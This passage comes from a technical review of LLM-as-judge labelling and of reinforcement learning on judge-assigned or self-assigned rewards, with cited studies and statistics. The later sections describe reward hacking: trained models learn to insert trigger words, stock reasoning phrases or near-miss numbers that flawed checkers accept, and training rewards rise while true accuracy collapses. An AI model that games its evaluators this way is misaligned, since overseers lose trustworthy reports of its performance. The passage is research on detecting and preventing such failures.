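Using the same error rates for both models made the comparison worse than no correction, and the interval was far from the true value. The formula divides any mismatch in the error rates by *J*, so a small *J* magnifies it. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was then too wide to be useful. The tuned method correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead.

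On the mathematics questions, the difference in *J* between the two models was small enough to be chance, and their true accuracies were almost equal. Yet the formula with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Finding no significant difference in *J* is therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates, especially when two models are close in accuracy.

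The safest plan is to label a random sample of every model's answers on every type of task and use the tuned method on each. If that costs too much, it is better to compare fewer models.

A new judge or prompt also needs a new audit, and a larger judge is not always more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had Qwen3 judges of different sizes choose the better of two responses. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy from 46.3% to 67.8% on one dataset but lowered it from 77.9% to 76.9% on another. To audit a new judge, the researcher only has to run it on the same sample, because the hand labels describe the answers and remain valid. A new candidate model writes new answers, which need new hand labels.

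### Whether more judges can replace hand labels

A panel of model judges costs much less than a person, and a majority vote would remove most of the judges' mistakes if those mistakes were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far real panels fall short of this. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

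Kohli converts the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of effective votes,

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a *φ* of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have been correct about 94% of the time. On two other datasets of the same kind, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

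Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since their errors were almost as correlated as those of judges from the same company. Asking the judges for step-by-step reasoning made their errors more correlated. No stable method of weighting the votes recovered more than 11% of the shortfall, even when the weights were based on the true labels.

The panel did beat the average judge, which was right about 67.5% of the time, and nobody can identify the best judge without hand labels. Many of the sentence pairs are also ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may reflect a different but reasonable reading. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation, since the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

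Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same problem in a task much closer to success labelling. They used Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, to decide whether medical chatbots' replies met particular criteria. They then took Jev's 12 most confident errors, as judged by doctors, and compared them with the verdicts of three ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In 32 of the 36 comparisons, the language model had given the same wrong verdict. Independent errors would have produced about 10 matches, given how often each model made that kind of mistake elsewhere.

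Disagreement among the doctors can't explain this, because they were unanimous on 11 of the 12 items. But the 12 items are an extreme selection. Over all 92 of Jev's errors, the three judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, against 27.5% expected. If one of these judges had audited Jev in place of a person, it would on average have missed more than half of Jev's mistakes, and Jev would have looked far more accurate than it was. A majority vote of the three was no better than the best single judge. Requiring every judge to accept an answer may not help much either, as Zhou found with the three-judge panel that marked GSM8K answers in the self-training experiment described earlier.

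The best case for relying on consensus comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*. They trained a small network to adjust ten judges' votes between pairs of answers so that each judge's ranking of the models moved towards the panel's average. The judges' average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Consensus can therefore correct a poor judge, but Zhang and colleagues accept that it may make a good one slightly worse, and that a bias shared by most of the panel will remain. Consensus also can't provide a TPR or an FPR, since both require the true labels.

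A panel is more useful for deciding which answers a person should check. In Kohli's main dataset, the majority label was right on 90.9% of the items where the judges were unanimous and 63.1% of the items where they disagreed. A labeller could oversample the disputed items and weight the results as before. The sample must still include some unanimous items, because otherwise the audit will miss every error that all the judges share.

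### Consistency is not accuracy

Running one judge several times costs even less, but it measures how much chance affects the verdicts, not whether they are correct. A judge that accepts every answer will give the same verdicts on every run, and a mistake that comes from a false belief or a misleading answer will usually recur.

Yang and colleagues repeatedly asked Qwen3 judges to choose between two responses on a benchmark designed to mislead judges, using a setting that let the verdicts vary. The judges still made mostly the same errors each time, with a correlation between runs of 0.94 to 0.97. The smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time on a single run, 47.5% with a majority of three and 48.2% with a majority of five, all slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

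Statistics borrowed from educational testing can hide the same gap. One of them, KR-20, measures whether the items on a checklist rank answers consistently, without needing true labels. On Zhu's science answers, KR-20 was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the true labels, which contain no errors, so a score of 0.52 doesn't show that the judge was mediocre. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed in quality.

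The comparison with true labels was far more informative. It showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of absent claims but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, and those five could be rewritten.

### What to report

A report should give readers enough detail to repeat the labelling and judge how far to trust the score. For the worked example, it could contain the following.

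| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model name and dated version, temperature, reasoning setting and date of the run |
| Prompt | The full text, and whether the judge saw a reference or the candidate's reasoning |
| Extraction | The rule or program that found the final answer, with its version and settings |
| Tolerance | The numerical rule, and whether code or the judge applied it |
| Invalid replies | How many came from the candidate and how many from the judge, and how each was counted |
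| Audit | 200 random answers from this model, labelled without sight of the verdicts |
| Error rates | TPR 114/120 (95%, interval 90% to 98%); FPR 16/80 (20%, interval 13% to 30%) |
| Score | Pass rate 65%; corrected accuracy 60% (55% to 65%), by the tuned method |

The raw counts let readers recalculate the intervals or apply a different correction. For comparisons between models, Fiedler also recommends reporting *J* for each model and stating whether the models shared error rates. The model version matters because companies can change the model behind a name. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that most of the model names they used did not fix a version, so the same requests may return different verdicts later.

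Invalid replies from the judge are easy to overlook and can change what the score covers. In Zhu's experiment, the program couldn't read the judge's output for 30 of the 210 answers. Those failures removed every answer to two of the 15 questions, so the error rates describe only the other 13. When Yang and colleagues made pairs of judges debate, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points, but their program had recorded unreadable first-round replies as votes for response A. Nobody had kept the original text, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

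Keeping the judge's raw replies avoids that. The audit should also treat invalid replies as the main score does. If the score counts them as rejections, the audit must too, so that the measured TPR accounts for correct answers rejected because the judge's reply was invalid.

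## Training a model on labels it gave itself

An audit measures a judge's error rates on a fixed set of answers. Training shifts the model toward whatever answers the judge accepts, so error rates measured at the start can be badly wrong within fifty steps.

### How a label becomes a reward

In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model writes several answers to one question, and the judge gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each it rejects. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

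Suppose a model answers the cycling problem eight times and gives the correct 24 km/h twice and 25 km/h six times. With correct labels, each 24 has an advantage of about +1.7 and each 25 has −0.6, so training makes 24 more likely. If the judge also accepts one of the 25s because its explanation sounds unusually confident, all three accepted answers have an advantage of +1.3. Training then makes the confident tone and the wrong method more likely, so the judge accepts more answers of this kind. This can happen without the model intending to fool the judge. If the judge accepts all eight answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

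### Errors unrelated to the answer

Some errors do much less harm. Suppose the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct, and are otherwise random. A correct answer then earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. Subtracting the group average removes the part they share and leaves the difference, which is J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J / *σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the reward. If *b* is the share of wrong answers and *η* sets the size of the training steps, then in their model

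rate of change of *b* = −*η* · (J / *σ*) · *b*²(1 − *b*)².

Training eliminates wrong answers if J is positive and right answers if J is negative. If J is zero, it favors neither. For a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20, and a model that is right 20% of the time, J / *σ* is 1.57, compared with 2.5 for perfect labels. The learning signal is about 63% as strong, so training should take longer but reach the same result. The equation also implies that a model that never produces a right answer can't learn one this way, however good the labels are.

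Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python programs, and its accuracy did switch from rising to falling as J passed zero. The prediction about the endpoint held less well in runs of limited length. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

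A positive J does not guarantee a good result, because some models tolerate much more label noise than others. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowers the average J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, less than four points below the 75.85% it reached with correct rewards. Because the starting score was so low, much of the gain probably came from learning to present answers in the expected format, which may not require accurate labels. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on only 30% of the questions, where J was 0.4. In another study, which fixed the amount of training and penalized moving far from the original model, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

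### Errors the model can learn to trigger

A judge's mistakes are rarely random and tend to depend on features such as length, fluency or format, which a model can learn to produce or avoid. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding one error at a time to a perfect checker for sums with decimals. They trained two models with each version of the checker for 500 steps and then measured true accuracy.

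| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
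| Accepts any answer containing a word linked to a bad method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

False rejections did little harm when the model could avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then learned to do the sums.

The two rules that accept any answer containing a particular word show that the FPR alone does not predict the damage. With the polite word, the model added the word and still calculated mostly correctly. The other word was part of a way of answering that usually gave wrong results, and the model learned to answer that way as well as to use the word. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference as the average advantage, under correct labels, of the answers that contain a phrase. They trained OLMo with 51 short phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative average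 advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one made accuracy level off too early. Rare phrases with a negative average advantage did almost no harm, because the model stopped using them before it could learn that they were rewarded.

A checker that accepts wrong answers only when they contain an uncommon word can have a J close to 1 before training and still ruin the model. Accepting a smaller range of wrong answers can also lower final accuracy. When Egashira and colleagues accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer instead of both, the initial FPR fell, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo.

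A numerical tolerance that is reasonable for scoring may be unsafe as a reward. With the symmetric tolerance, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, because the model had learned to get close and exact answers earned no more reward than close ones. The results were worse for a model that already followed instructions and could produce nearly correct sums from the start. Its accuracy eventually fell at every tolerance tested except 0.01%, where it stayed level.

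The same thing happens with real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept answers opening with a stock phrase about reasoning. After training, 94.26% of the model's outputs consisted of such a phrase. Another judge's errors made training collapse in five of ten runs on mathematics, mostly into empty answers. In Zhou's self-training experiment, the judge's J started at 0.31. That should have been enough for learning if the errors had been random, but only the pass rate rose.

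### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

A model that writes its own reference answers makes a different kind of error. If a reference answer is wrong, every attempt at the question that matches it is marked correct. Zhu and Kang tested the effect of such errors by training on a model's own answers after removing the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with correct labels when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Real annotation errors in database queries lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%. Methods designed to handle noisy labels did no better than basic GRPO, and one of them failed even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

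These results are consistent with the experiment with reversed rewards. Reversing the reward on a question favours all the wrong answers, so they compete with one another, whereas a wrong answer key consistently favours one answer that the model is already fairly likely to give.

A model trained entirely on wrong labels ended up only about ten points behind. Much of the benefit of training on these benchmarks evidently doesn't depend on whether the labels are right, which matters for any claim that a model has improved itself.

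### Why majority voting works and then fails

Training on majority labels can produce large gains at first. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on the unlabelled questions of the AIME 2024 competition, and its score on those same questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for longer and on more data, using about 17,000 mathematics problems with eight answers to each. Early on, the model matched, and sometimes beat, one trained on the answer key. Then its test scores fell while its reward kept rising. In the run cited earlier from Gupta and Joshi's review, reward accuracy (the share of answers that get the right label) fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He and colleagues varied the settings and tried four other rewards based on the model's own confidence, but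 nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps.

Each training step makes the model's most common answer more common. In He and colleagues' analysis, a step can multiply the odds of the majority answer by up to e^(1/*β*), where *β* is the strength of a penalty for changing the model. With *β* = 1, an answer that starts at 40% could rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three steps. When they trained on four problems separately, the share of the most common answer rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps. In a related test with a confidence reward, they trained on 25 problems one at a time. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, its top answer stayed the same and its confidence in that answer rose.

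This also explains why reward accuracy can look good at first. When the majority answer to a question is wrong, the earlier formula gives a reward accuracy of 1 − *m* − *c*, where *m* and *c* are the shares of the majority answer and the correct answer. As *m* approaches 1, reward accuracy approaches 0. It can therefore fall a long way without any majority answer changing, just because the model gives the same wrong answer more often. But in some of He and colleagues' runs it fell below 1%, so nearly every majority answer was wrong by then, including many that had presumably been right.

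The collapse came sooner when each vote used more answers. Runs with 32 answers per question collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer finished the whole dataset without collapsing. A larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, so training reinforces that answer faster.

Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without changing much else. In one run, they trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong, and the model's scores on two other math tests still rose. A gain after majority-vote training is therefore weak evidence that the votes were right.

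A model's own verdicts can work better as rewards when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues tried this with Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The model judged its own expressions, and its true success rate kept rising even though reward accuracy dipped around step 200 and then recovered to above 0.5. The untuned model improved with only one of two judging prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from above 60% to above 80%. This is encouraging, but a judge can check a Countdown answer without solving the puzzle, which is not true of most questions in this field.

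### Scores can rise with random rewards

The strongest reason to doubt claims of self-improvement is that some models improve even when the rewards contain no information. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so correct labels added fewer than eight points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

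Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that clipping, a limit on how much a single update can change the model, happens to strengthen the model's useful habit of reasoning in the style of code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. When given 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third group found gains in other model families too and attributes them to the strength of the original model.

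A rise in accuracy after training on self-assigned labels doesn't show that the labels were good. A fair test needs a second run with random labels, a benchmark newer than the model, and models from more than one family. Such tests are still uncommon, and 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model. The rise from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 also came from a Qwen2.5-Math model, and Gupta and Joshi think the model may already have been trained on those questions.

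### Rewriting instructions with no label at all

Agents can also try to improve themselves by editing the documents they work from. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied "skills", short guides in which an expert explains how to do a kind of task. Six models rewrote each skill thirty times, instructed to find problems and improve it. They had no tasks to test the skills on, no results and no judge, and each rewrite replaced the previous one. In effect, this process worked like a judge that accepts everything, which has a J of zero.

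Each model then used its own rewritten skills on SkillsBench, a set of 87 agent tasks that programs check. The average pass rate was 7.1 points lower than with the original skills after one rewrite, 10.9 points lower after five and 14.6 points lower after thirty. All six models did worse. The table shows the average pass rates, including those after Guo and colleagues restored some of the lost content.

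| Benchmark | Expert's skill | After 30 rewrites | Content the model might write itself restored | Content only the expert supplied restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | 25.7% | 30.1% | 34.5% |
| LogicBench (logical reasoning) | 86.2% | 71.4% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | 89.7% | 78.7% | 80.0% | 83.1% |

On LogicBench, the models scored no higher with the final skills than with no skill. On MedCalc-Bench, the final skills lowered scores slightly from the 81.1% the models achieved without one.

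To find out what the rewrites had removed, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills from a one-sentence description of the topic, without seeing the expert's version. They split the expert's skill into items such as list entries and blocks of code, and a judge decided which items each document contained. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items found in all ten self-written skills remained, compared with 23.1% of the items found in none, which the models could learn only from the expert.

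The judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, was also one of the six models that did the rewriting. Guo and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol repeat the judgments for 20 tasks, using only Luna's documents. The difference in survival between the expert-only items and the others was 49.5 points with Luna as the judge and 52.5 with Sol. Both judges come from OpenAI and could share mistakes, and Guo and colleagues report no human check. The judge also counted any changed item as lost, even if the change corrected an error. The restoration results are better evidence that the loss mattered, because programs scored the tasks. Restoring the expert-only items recovered 8.8 points on SkillsBench, twice as much as restoring the other lost items.

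### How much outside checking restores

The training record can't show whether a rising reward means better answers. Suppose the judge starts with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20, and the pass rate rises from 65% to 85%. If the error rates haven't changed, accuracy has risen from 60% to 87%. But the pass rate would also reach 85% if accuracy stayed at 60% and the FPR rose to 0.70. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove more generally that if the judge is the only source of information, the whole training record looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so no monitor that relies on it can be sure of detecting the errors.

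Moya and colleagues also tested how much outside checking helps. A small model had to replace a series of digits, but the checker looked only at the last two, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. They then revealed the true labels of some accepted answers during training and adjusted each update to make the known errors less likely. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter. The task was favourable because they had first taught the model to produce correct answers about 30% of the time.

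Results on harder tasks also suggest that partial checking can be enough, if it goes to the right places:

- One system reviewed by Gupta and Joshi had the proof checker Lean test the majority answer. Its average scores on nine benchmarks matched those of training on true labels for three models (35.40 against 35.56, for example). Only 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches the original question.
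- Buying trusted labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.
- A tool-based check in which only 25% to 39% of the accepted answers were correct still improved majority voting in all 15 comparisons when it adjusted the weight of each vote. Using it to discard answers outright made the results worse.
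- Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker once every ten steps, which was mostly enough to stop accuracy from levelling off early. Preventing the collapse required it every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

Gupta and Joshi advise researchers to report the true reward beside the training reward, and to measure the judge's false positive and false negative rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. For most projects this means setting aside a few hundred questions with trusted answers and testing the model on them regularly. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about ±7 points when accuracy is near 50%, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline. He et al. propose using the step at which majority-vote training collapses to predict how well a model will respond to ordinary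 training, and say that this needs no true labels. But they define the collapse by reward accuracy, which can't be calculated without true labels.

Keeping the results for each question also helps, because average accuracy can hide the fact that a model has lost the ability to solve many problems. In one study of majority-vote training that Gupta and Joshi cite, the models lost 21.6% of the problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.
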